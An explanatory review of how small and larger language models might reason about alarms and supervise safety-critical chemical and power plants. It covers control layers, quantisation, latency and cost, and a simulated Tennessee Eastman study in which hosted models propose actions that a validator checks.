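# Small language models for reasoning in safety-critical cyber-physical systems: reliability and oversight

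## Physical control systems and small language models

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on a physical process, such as a power grid, a reactor or a chemical plant. Engineers call the hardware and software involved operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. The system is safety-critical if a wrong action can injure people, wreck equipment or release something harmful. Conventional control software has run these systems for decades, but engineers have recently begun to experiment with using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reason about alarms and trends and propose what to do when a process goes wrong. Some favour small language models, which can run on a plant's own hardware. Others would place larger models above the conventional controls, and still others would keep language models out of safety decisions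 altogether.

### A pressure vessel and its controls

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant whose first vessel is a heated, stirred reactor. Liquid isopropanol flows in, and most of it turns into acetone. The reaction also gives off hydrogen, which collects above the liquid and leaves through a vent valve. The pressure is normally 3.0 bar, but it rises if the valve lets out less hydrogen than the reaction makes. All the figures below for this vessel come from the simulation, and the paper states that the limits are not recommended settings for a real installation.

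The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the parts of a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator (here the vent valve) makes the correction. Regulatory control refers to the fast feedback loops that hold temperatures, pressures and levels at their setpoints.

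Most chemical processes rely on a very simple controller for this, the proportional-integral or PI controller, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Its output is

u = b + K·e + I

where b is the normal valve position, e is the setpoint minus the measurement, K is a fixed gain and I is a running total of past errors. Suppose the vessel's pressure reads 3.2 bar. The error is −0.2 bar and the gain of this loop is −0.10, so the proportional term comes to +0.02. Taking the output as a fraction of full opening, the valve opens at once by a further 2 percentage points. The integral term then grows for as long as the error lasts, and with this loop's settings a constant error would add another 2 points every 18 minutes. The loop therefore keeps pushing until the pressure is back at its setpoint. It recalculates once a minute,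 and in the authors' tests it needed 33 minutes to settle after a change of setpoint.

A PI loop works from one measurement and moves one valve. Pressure in the vessel also depends on heating and on the feed, each of which has its own controls. Model predictive control handles such variables together. At every time step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the process to find the sequence of moves that gives the best result over the coming period without crossing a limit. It usually applies the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. On this vessel, it could calculate that extra heat now will mean extra hydrogen later, and open the vent early. The method works well only if its model is accurate, and *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) points out that wear or damage can change how a plant behaves. The simulated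 plant uses eight PI loops instead of model predictive control.

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes how chemical plants layer these methods. At the top, an optimiser picks the most economically favourable operating point. Below it, the supervisory layer, usually with model predictive control, turns that choice into setpoints, and the regulatory layer acts on them within seconds. The supervisory layer also makes slower, non-numerical decisions, such as changing the operating mode or starting a standby pump. On the example vessel, a supervisor may request only pressures between 2.5 and 3.4 bar.

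Human operators do much of this supervisory work. They watch the process on screens, change setpoints and follow written procedures, but seldom move a valve themselves. Their hardest task is handling abnormal situations, in which a fault or disturbance takes the process outside the conditions its controllers were designed for. In one fault in the simulation, for example, the vent valve loses most of its travel over ten minutes, until it can open to only 20%. The PI loop calls for a wider opening than the valve can deliver. The operator has to recognise that the valve is at fault and slow hydrogen production instead, for instance by lowering the reactor temperature. Cutting the feed can leave the reactor hotter, even though it looks just as sensible, because the incoming liquid also absorbs heat. A single fault may set off several alarms at once, and the operator has to find their common cause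 before the pressure reaches a protective limit.

A safety instrumented system enforces that limit. It is independent protective equipment, with its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, that brings a plant to a safe state when a hard limit is reached. Functional safety standards assign each of its functions a safety integrity level, which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. On the example vessel, the system stops the heating and fully opens the vent and a separate blowdown valve at 4.00 bar. At 4.35 bar, it also restricts the feed and shuts the plant down.

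Independent protection matters most when the ordinary controls are working from bad information. In another simulated fault, the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The PI loop closes the vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0 bar, which would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar. The protective logic trips first, at 4.00 bar, because in the simulation it uses the true pressure rather than the faulty reading. Real plants approximate this with separate instruments. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the other controls, though some modern products let the two communicate.

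A supervisor can change the regulatory loop's setpoint, and the safety instrumented system can override both the supervisor and the loop. None of them can repair a stuck valve, so a vent may open only 20% even when the protective logic correctly commands it to open fully.

### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe these layers. It sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels from 0 to 5. The version below is from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. That document associates language models mainly with levels 4 and 5. The last column applies the Purdue model to the vessel.

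| Level | Contents | On the example vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Pressure sensor and vent valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, often rugged industrial computers called programmable logic controllers | The PI loop that moves the vent |
| 2 | Local supervision: control-room screens and the systems behind them | Alarms, trends and setpoint changes |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management and archives of plant data | Pressure records and maintenance planning |
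| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Orders and production targets |

The table has no row for the safety instrumented system, which is better thought of as alongside the hierarchy than as one of its levels.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It calculates these probabilities using a large set of stored numbers called parameters. Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text.

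That procedure is not specific to valves or pressures. To use a model in a plant, engineers turn alarms, trends and equipment lists into text, and have other software translate the reply into a command. They can also restrict the reply to an action interface, a fixed list of actions with permitted ranges. In the simulated plant, that list includes setpoint changes and pump starts but excludes anything that would bypass a trip. Developers usually build some randomness into the choice of tokens, as CISA and its partners note, so the same alarms can produce different answers, a property unfamiliar in control engineering.

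A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate the next one, so a long problem becomes a series of shorter ones. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation spent on these steps for one answer, and more effort takes more time. A model that produces 20 tokens a second needs 100 seconds to write 2,000 tokens of working, and the vent loop would have recalculated once or twice in that time. Reasoning models do not have to be large. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released some with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, which it trained on the output of a much larger model.

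Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, such as pairs of plant conditions and correct responses. It changes the values of the parameters but leaves their number roughly the same. A common shortcut is to freeze the original parameters and train a small added set. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for a small model and estimates that the training takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

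Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. The sum is short. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so

7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes 3.5 GB. The 16-bit version needs a fairly expensive consumer graphics card, while the 4-bit version fits in an ordinary laptop. On top of this, both need working memory for the text in progress, which grows with the text's length and so with the amount of reasoning. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so quantisation rounds every parameter. This will change some of the model's answers, so the 4-bit version needs its own testing even if the 16-bit version has already been tested.

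### What counts as small

There is no standard definition of a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* defines it as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests quickly enough to be practical, and it calls every other language model large. It adds that, as of 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters would qualify. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters alongside definitions based on hardware, and no universal threshold. Looser usage extends the term to models with 40 billion parameters, which take 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter and can fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

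Whether a model counts as small can depend on the definition. Shirali and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the large model in their experiments, but with about 32 billion parameters it would be small under the 40-billion limit. The hardware definition is more useful for a plant, which needs a model that runs fast enough on equipment the site can own and maintain. However, that boundary moves whenever hardware or quantisation improves, so a parameter count still helps when comparing studies from different years.

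A model can be cheap to call and still be large. The price of a call to a hosted model depends on how much computation each token takes and how busy the supplier can keep its machines, while the memory required depends on the total number of parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token can be cheap to call, but it needs 50 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. A supplier may also offer a model at a low price without releasing its parameters. GPT-5 nano, one of the four models that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, is low-priced, but OpenAI runs it on hosted servers and a plant cannot install it.

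Readers can also mistake a test of a small model for a test on limited hardware. Shirali and colleagues ran their small models through an online service, and they state that "small" means compact enough to consider for limited hardware. A good result from such a study is evidence about the model's answers, but it doesn't show how fast the model would run in a cabinet beside the reactor.

### Where a language model can sit

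A language model can occupy four places in relation to a control system, and the distance from the valve shrinks with each.

As a design-time helper, the model drafts controller code, tuning values or test cases. For the vessel, it might write the vent loop program. Engineers check the draft with ordinary methods, and the model plays no part once the controller is in service. As an adviser, the model reads live data and suggests a cause or a remedy, and the operator decides what to do. For example, it might suggest that the vent has lost capacity and point to the relevant procedure.

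As a supervisory decision-maker, the model issues the change itself, for example a lower temperature setpoint, while the PI loops and the safety instrumented system keep running beneath it. *OperAItor* tests this arrangement. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes the model setting targets every few seconds or minutes, while the fast controller holds the last target until a new one arrives. If the model fails to respond, the vent loop keeps regulating to the old setpoint. This is harmless in steady operation but may not be during a fault, when the old setpoint could be wrong.

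Finally, the model can be part of the feedback loop and calculate the actuator commands directly. Language models are too slow for loops that must respond in milliseconds, but some robots already work this way at lower speeds. Du and Chan give the example of RT-2, a Google model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and find essentially no formal guarantees for it. Across their survey, less can be proved about the behaviour of the whole system when the model is more tightly coupled to the fast loop.

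Most published uses are design help and advice, although this is the judgement of researchers who surveyed the field, not a count. Du and Chan call design-time work the largest body of literature that engineers could deploy immediately, but their classification has no separate category for models used as advisers. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes language models in control engineering mainly as aids to controller design and research that extend what engineers can do rather than replace them.

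## The case for small models running on site

The general argument for small models comes from work on software agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses the replies to choose its next action, such as searching a database or changing a setpoint. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA observe that most of these calls repeat a few narrow tasks with little variation. They conclude that small models are powerful enough for most of the work, suit it better operationally and cost less to run.

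### The argument from narrow tasks

An agent uses very little of what a large model can do. Developers write long prompts and surrounding code to restrict a general-purpose model to one small job, so Belcak and colleagues expect a small model fine-tuned for that job to suffice. They also think a model trained on only one output format is less likely to make formatting mistakes, which matters because the code that reads the reply expects an exact layout.

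Small models do not have this reliability by default. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on ordinary processors, using prompts that supplied the correct tool and every value the model needed. The best result was a usable tool call in 79% of cases, and only 5% of the replies in that condition were valid without software first extracting the call.

Belcak and colleagues claim that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. Their evidence is fairly thin, consisting of a survey and three web articles, one of them from an AI company. Still, the figure is roughly what one would expect, because a conventional model uses all its parameters for every token and the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many. The ratio doesn't apply to large models that use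 only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

Under this proposal, an agent would use small models by default and call a large one "selectively and sparingly", for example when a task needs general reasoning or open-ended conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) describes a similar design, in which software estimates how uncertain the small model is and passes hard cases to the large one. This works well in an office, but in a plant without an outside connection, the agent can call the large model only if the site hosts it too.

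The main objection to small models comes from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add parameters and training data. If these laws hold, a large model should beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies usually keep the model's architecture constant, whereas developers now design different architectures for small models. The studies also leave out fine-tuning, they argue, and a small model can use more reasoning effort. Their last argument is that agents break complex problems into sub-tasks so simple that broad understanding adds little.

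This reply only has to show that the small model reaches the reliability the task requires. It doesn't show that the model would match a large one given the same training and effort. The standard is reasonable, but somebody has to test the model against it for each task. The point about sub-tasks is weaker for abnormal situations. When the vent valve on the example vessel sticks, lowering the temperature is simple, but it is harder to work out that this is the right action.

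"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" examines three open-source agents and estimates that small models could reliably handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of their model calls. These estimates are judgements, since the study did not replace the models and measure the result. The paper expects small models to struggle with the remaining calls, which include adaptive planning, debugging and errors that follow no fixed pattern. An abnormal situation in a plant looks more like those calls than the routine ones.

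NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells processors that run small models on site, and its developer website summarises the paper and then presents NVIDIA's own Nemotron models and NeMo software. The company also sells processors to the data centres that serve large models, so it stands to gain from their use too.

### The version for cyber-physical systems

*Efficient reasoning with small language models*, a 2025 Research Square preprint, applies the argument to cyber-physical systems. According to its abstract, large models are often impractical in safety-critical settings because of their heavy computation, delay and energy use. The paper proposes small models as "efficient and reliable reasoning backbones", provided they have some help.

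They assess small models on four metrics: inference efficiency, fine-tuning agility, edge deployment and parameter utilisation. Belcak and colleagues use the same four terms in their argument about cost. They use inference efficiency to mean the time, energy and computation an answer takes, and fine-tuning agility to mean how quickly developers can add or correct a behaviour. Edge deployment means running on local hardware. Parameter utilisation is the share of a model's parameters that contributes to an answer, which may be higher in small models. All four matter to a plant's budget, but none measures safety. The abstract also mentions experiments on accuracy and controllability, but it gives no figures and doesn't name a model or a physical process.

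Four techniques provide this help. Self-consistency means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. With feedback verification, a checker returns its objections to the model for another attempt. Tools let the model hand arithmetic or simulation to other software. The abstract does not define explicit control scaffolding, but it presumably means that conventional code fixes the order of the steps and the model fills them in. For the example vessel, such code might ask the model for the likely cause of the high pressure, ask it for one action from the permitted list, and then simulate that action.

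The claim is about a small model inside a larger system. A large model could use the same aids, so the reasons for preferring a small one are mostly practical.

### Network, data and versions

The *SLM-Agents* workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists latency, privacy, connectivity and cost as the problems with depending on the cloud. Plant engineers say they also need the model to stay the same from month to month.

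Connectivity is the simplest of these. A hosted model is unavailable whenever the connection is down, which may happen just when the model is needed, for instance if the site cuts its outside links during a cyberattack while the vent valve is failing. Some plants do not allow the connection at all. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on a single local server and is used at two gas-fired plants. Fu and Gabriel work for GE Vernova, which makes the plants' controllers. After a trip, an engineer can ask which conditions could have caused it. Ordinary software traces the control logic, and the language model puts the result into words. The assistant can read plant data but cannot write to the control system.

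This is a real installation, not a simulation, but the paper reports no measurements of whether it shortens operators' response times. It is better evidence for local models than for small ones, because the tests used a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, well above the usual limit of 10 billion for a small model. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes about 35 GB, and it ran on a machine with 128 GB of memory. A plant that can buy a bigger server can run a bigger model, so running on site is a reason to choose a small model only to the extent that the site's hardware is limited.

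Rules on plant data are another reason to run small models on site. At both gas plants, site policy prevents operational data from leaving. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) extends this to training. It describes a model sized to be trained and run on a single graphics processor, so that nuclear documents would never have to leave the facility. Many banks and other companies also cannot send confidential data to an outside model at all, according to a reader's letter published by NVIDIA (2025).

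In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic to run grid simulations on public data. They suggest that utilities with confidential grid models may prefer local language models in production, but caution that local models may currently lag behind the best hosted ones in reasoning on complex engineering tasks.

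A test result applies to the model that engineers tested, but a supplier may change a hosted model without notice, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. A model on the plant's own server changes only when the plant updates it. The tutorial recommends recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults before accepting an update. The new version passes if the validator, the software that checks each proposed action, accepts its proposals, even if their wording differs from the old version's.

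Even a fixed version of a model can give different answers to the same alarms. It also keeps whatever faults it had when the plant installed it, and the plant loses any monitoring the supplier would have done.

### Cost and energy

*Are Large Language Models Economically Viable for Industry Deployment?* (Mohammad, Ray and colleagues, 2026) measured cost, energy and delay on old, widely used hardware. Its benchmark, EDGE-EVAL, ran models on Tesla T4 graphics processors with 16 GB of memory each. It covered three model sizes from each of two families, LLaMA and Qwen, fine-tuned for three tasks, none of which involves controlling anything: summarising news articles, answering questions from a supplied text, and conversation. Four combinations of fine-tuning method and numerical precision brought the total to 72 variants.

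The table gives their median results for three models at 4 bits per parameter. The break-even point is the number of requests after which running a local model costs less than paying for a hosted one. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, scored the conversations for helpfulness. The summary score measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Break-even point | Energy per request | Helpfulness, 1 to 10 | Summary score, 0 to 1 |
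|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 14 requests | 2.50 joules | 6.72 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 33 requests | 5.39 joules | 7.57 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 39 requests | 8.90 joules | 7.66 | 0.89 |

The smallest model used less than a third of the energy of the largest, and its processor drew a steady 35 watts or so, low enough for a cabinet without a fan. The model was noticeably worse at conversation and summaries, but about equal at answering from a supplied text. Mohammad and colleagues describe the larger models' quality gains as marginal, though a plant operator might disagree if the same gap appeared in fault diagnosis.

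Quantising the models to 4 bits cut energy per request by 57 to 61% and usually kept quality within a few per cent of the 16-bit versions. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose helpfulness score fell from 7.46 to 6.75. An engineer could not have predicted this drop from the other models' results.

The break-even figures look better than they are. The authors calculate them as

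break-even requests = (training cost + set-up cost) ÷ (hosted price per request − local cost per request).

Even if a local model saved a dollar on every request, 14 requests would recover only 14 dollars, so the set-up cost cannot include much engineering time or the purchase of the processor. In a plant, engineers also have to collect the equipment lists, interlocks and operating limits the model needs, which Vyas and colleagues consider the dominant cost of deployment. That cost would be much the same for a hosted model.

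Cost per token also depends on how busy the hardware is. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025), both at NVIDIA, ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on the Jetson AGX Orin, a compact NVIDIA computer for robots and other machines. They put the cost at $0.30 per million tokens, against $4.40 for output from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. About $0.28 of the $0.30 is for hardware, counting only the hours it is in use. If the computer worked 1% of the time, which seems plausible for one that waits for abnormal situations, the hardware would cost about $28 per million tokens and the hosted model would be cheaper. Belcak and colleagues accept a version of this objection, calling the economy of scale in large data centres a valid point and the question still open.

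Price is unlikely to decide whether a safety-critical plant uses hosted or on-site models. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used hosted models to supervise a simulated chemical plant and paid between $0.07 and $2.32 for each fault or operating change. At the rate Kubwimana and Huang assume, the Orin's hardware costs about $400 a year. Both amounts are small compared with the value of the production a plant loses in one unnecessary shutdown.

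### A time budget for the example vessel

A local model has no network delay and no queue of other customers, so its delay should be easier to predict. Kubwimana and Huang tested this on the Orin. They found that the time for an answer is close to

time = time to read the prompt + number of output tokens × time per token.

The time per token was about 0.024 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.10 for 8 billion and 0.186 for 14 billion. On 50 questions not used to fit the formula, its predictions were off by less than 1% on average. The next table applies the formula to a prompt of 1,000 tokens, about enough for a list of alarms and recent trends.

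| Model size | Brief answer (40 tokens) | Answer with reasoning (1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.2 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 8 billion | 5.1 seconds | 102 seconds |
| 14 billion | 9.5 seconds | 190 seconds |

The formula requires the number of tokens, which is unknown until the model has finished. A plant can cap that number, but the model may then stop before it reaches a conclusion. Reasoning can also take much longer on this hardware for little gain in accuracy. On 150 general-knowledge questions, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model took 2.5 seconds per question and got 58.3% right, while a reasoning model of the same size took 143 seconds and got 61.7%. This result counts against the argument that small models can make up for their size by reasoning more.

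The layers of the vessel's controls allow different response times, and no model in the table is quick enough for the fastest layers. Protective functions may have only milliseconds to act. The turbine controllers that Fu and Gabriel worked with repeat their logic every few tens of milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds a cycle, a controller would complete about 125 cycles while the 8-billion-parameter model produced its brief answer.

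Regulatory loops commonly recalculate every second or every few seconds. A model that takes five seconds to answer would miss several cycles of a one-second loop. The vessel's pressure loop recalculates only once a minute, which in principle leaves enough time for a five-second answer, but the PI controller does the same calculation almost instantly and always gets the same result.

Supervisory decisions can take minutes. Suppose the vent has stuck and the pressure is at 3.4 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute. (These rates are invented for the example.) It will reach the protective limit of 4.00 bar in 12 minutes. If a lower reactor temperature takes 5 minutes to slow the production of hydrogen, the supervisor has 7 minutes to act. The 8-billion-parameter model takes 102 seconds to reason and answer. If the validator rejects the answer, a second attempt brings the total to about three and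 a half minutes, plus the time for the checks, which is still within the 7 minutes. Self-consistency with five answers generated one after another would take eight and a half minutes, too late to prevent a trip. Generating them in parallel would be quicker, provided the hardware has spare capacity.

A hosted large model could meet the same deadline. In one case, Alhazmi's simulation set the model's action to take effect three minutes after the alarm, to represent decision time. Vyas and colleagues consider hosted models comfortably fast enough for supervisory tasks that allow tens of seconds per decision. Since both kinds of model are too slow for protection and usually fast enough for supervision, local models have a clear speed advantage only when a decision has to come within a few seconds or the connection fails.

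Even the advantage in average speed can be slight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model control the temperature of a simulated room. It averaged 3.84 seconds per decision, including the extra corrections it needed, compared with 4.50 seconds for GPT-4o and 6.28 seconds for DeepSeek-V3, both large models. The study did not measure how much the delay varied or how long the slowest answers took, and a plant's operators would need to know both. Speed also depends heavily on hardware. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026), a server with a graphics processor was faster than an Orin, which was faster than a server without a graphics processor.

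Running a model on site does not by itself make the slowest answers fast. Fu and Gabriel first let their model choose its own sequence of database searches. Half the answers arrived within 14.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 108.6 seconds. When they replaced the model's choices with fixed search plans, half the answers arrived within 4.8 seconds and the slowest 5% took more than 12.7 seconds. The model and the machine were the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from the conventional software around them.

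## The case for larger reasoning models above conventional control

Supporters of larger models begin their case with abnormal situations, which resemble the work Belcak and colleagues expect small models to do badly. They want a general reasoning model to take over the operator's job of finding the cause of the problem and deciding how to respond. The model would sit above the regulatory loops and choose from a short list of permitted actions, and the safety instrumented system would stay in place.

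### Why abnormal situations call for broad reasoning

Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemicals company SABIC, makes the argument in most detail. Outside the normal operating range, conventional automation can sound alarms and eventually trip the plant, but it can't do much else. Stopping is acceptable in some industries, such as when a driverless metro train has a problem, but stopping a chemical plant loses production and requires a shutdown and restart, when process-safety incidents concentrate. A person therefore has to keep the plant running while finding out what is wrong, a division of labour Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

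The task also differs in kind from regulation. A PI loop applies one formula, and engineers can prove properties of its behavior. There is no comparable formula for deciding whether high pressure in the example vessel comes from a stuck vent, too much heat or a faulty sensor. The operator has to weigh measurements that may be incomplete or contradictory, choose a correction, and order a shutdown only if no correction will work.

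Vyas and colleagues reach a similar position from the study of fault-tolerant control, which keeps a process safe after something breaks. Its established methods give certified, predictable responses to the faults that designers anticipated. They have no response to other faults, and the knowledge needed to devise one is scattered across diagrams, interlock lists and informal procedures, all of which a language model can read. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues uses the model as a "constrained supervisory planner", which proposes actions but cannot carry them out. It also advises against using a language model when rules already cover the problem, when the faults are few enough for fixed responses, or when the plant must react within milliseconds.

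Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, proposed using separate agents to operate the plant, validate each action and request another attempt, and hypothesised that this would make many different models more reliable. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reported preliminary tests on planning and temperature control, where performance approached that of classical methods. *From Detection to Action* (2026) restricts the model to suggesting candidate actions and leaves regulation, simulation and safety validation to conventional software.

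This is an argument for broad diagnosis, which does not strictly require a large model. Choosing a large one rests on the judgement that large models diagnose better. Vyas and colleagues share this judgement, writing that hosted services offer the strongest models and that local models reason less well for the same cost, but their tutorial reports no performance figures. Alhazmi's study does report them, so it is the main evidence for the position.

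### The simulated plant and its 13 scenarios

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, modelled on a real one, that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Control researchers have used it to compare methods ever since. Martin-Villalba, Urquia and Shao, in *Implementations of the Tennessee Eastman Process in Modelica*, list its main parts as a reactor that gives off heat, a separator, a stripper (a column that purifies the product), a compressor and a mixer. The process is open-loop unstable, so without controllers a small deviation keeps growing.

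The version in this study has 41 measurements and 12 quantities the controllers can adjust. An interlock shuts the plant down if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals (about 30 bar above atmospheric pressure) or a temperature of 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of three vessels gets too high or too low.

Alhazmi compared the language model with two conventional controllers. The baseline controller consisted of PI loops. The reference controller had the same loops and two additions from a published control strategy for this plant: composition trims, which adjust the mixture to keep the product at its specified grade, and override loops, which cut production as the plant nears a limit. The language model operated as a layer above the baseline controller. It could switch on either addition but not switch it off again, and Alhazmi did not tell it how the reference controller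 used them.

The 13 scenarios fall into three classes.

| Class | Scenarios | Under the baseline | The supervisor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | The plant stays within its limits | Leave the plant alone |
| Safety gap | 5 | Reactor pressure reaches the interlock | Prevent the trip and keep running |
| Quality gap | 3 | The plant stays within its limits but misses a new product grade | Reach the new grade |

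Alhazmi ran each scenario with three noise seeds. A seed fixes the random errors in the measurements, so every controller faced the same errors. This gave 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours for each configuration. An episode counted as a success if

no interlock tripped within 48 hours, and the model never ordered a shutdown.

Missing the product grade did not count as a failure under this rule. Alhazmi finalized the test scenarios before running any language model on them and developed the prompt on a separate set, which reduces the risk that the system was tuned to the test.

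### Inputs, actions and checks

The models were general-purpose, with no fine-tuning for the task and no worked examples in the prompt. Software called the model whenever a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between calls and at most 12 calls per episode.

Each call began with a process-state summary, which conventional software calculated from the measurements. It listed the active alarms, the trends over the past four hours, any valves at the end of their travel and any readings that did not add up, for example because more material seemed to enter a vessel than to leave or stay in it. It also showed how close the plant was to each hard limit, using

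time to limit = remaining margin ÷ rate of approach.

If the reactor pressure were 2,900 kilopascals and rising by 50 an hour (invented figures), the summary would give the time to the 3,000-kilopascal limit as (3,000 − 2,900) ÷ 50 = 2 hours. It would also include a projection of the pressure if nobody intervened.

The model had to return one diagnosis from a list of twelve, such as a change in feed composition, a sticking valve, a sensor fault or "unknown". It also returned one action from the action interface:

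- change one of nine setpoints, within set limits
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged 25% cut in production
- do nothing
- order an orderly shutdown.

The interface had no command for controlling a valve directly. The prompt ranked safety first, followed by equipment, availability, product quality and cost, and included an instruction to show restraint when a disturbance would correct itself.

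The model could try an action in a forward simulation before answering. The simulation used a nominal plant model and started from an estimate of the current state. Like an operator's simulator, it had no access to the true disturbance.

A validator then checked the proposal. Its static checks confirmed that the action was on the list, that the change was within its range and maximum step, that enough time had passed since the last change to the same setpoint, and that the episode's action limit had not been reached. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or overrides, the validator also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected any action that would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or push a pressure or temperature margin further below its minimum than doing nothing would. After a rejection,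 the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.

The model and the validator relied on the same nominal simulation, so an error in how it represents a fault can affect both.

### One decision from alarm to action

In the first safety-gap scenario, the composition of the reactants changes. In one episode, the reactor-pressure alarm sounded at 2.9 hours and the software called the model for the first time. The summary included the alarm, the margins and trends, and the projected pressure if the settings stayed the same.

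The model tested switching on the composition trims in the forward simulation, then returned its diagnosis and proposed that action. The validator ran its static checks and compared six simulated hours with the trims against six without them. The proposal passed and took effect at 2.95 hours, three minutes after the alarm.

The study fixed that delay in advance, and the simulated plant did not wait for the hosted service's actual reply. A slow answer carried no penalty, so the study gives no evidence about whether a model's real delays would matter.

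In one episode of this scenario that Alhazmi describes, the model switched on the trims, then cut production, and then adjusted the reactor level. The plant stayed below the pressure limit for the full 48 hours, whereas under the baseline it tripped at about six hours.

### Results for the four configurations

Alhazmi tested Claude Sonnet-5, from the US company Anthropic, at high and low reasoning effort, along with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All results are from simulation. A diagnosis counted as correct if the model gave a right answer on any call in the episode.

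| Configuration | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Correct diagnosis | Actions per episode | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | – | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | – | – | – |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 85% | 2.54 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 82% | 2.82 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 3.64 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 1.85 | $0.07 |

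The baseline tripped in all 15 safety-gap episodes and in no others. Every language model did much better, and Sonnet-5 at high effort matched the reference controller. With only 39 episodes, the differences among the four configurations are too small to rank them.

The improvement over the baseline comes entirely from five scenarios, repeated with different measurement noise, so it rests on fewer distinct cases than the total suggests. Four of the five involve the same fault, an imbalance in the reactants, which appears alone, with a second disturbance, in a milder form, and at higher production. The fifth is a loss of feed. This is a narrow range of faults to support a position based on the need for broad diagnosis.

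The model was also more cautious than the reference controller. In the safety-gap episodes, average peak pressure was 2,774 kilopascals under Sonnet-5 at high effort and 2,797 under the reference, but the model ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower. Alhazmi suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe, but did not test it.

The first version of the summary printed each target next to the measured value, but not the difference between them. In the quality-gap scenario where the required product grade dropped from 54 to 40 with no other disturbance, Sonnet-5 did nothing in all three episodes, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off its target composition. After Alhazmi had the software print the difference as well, the model corrected all nine quality-gap episodes, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points.

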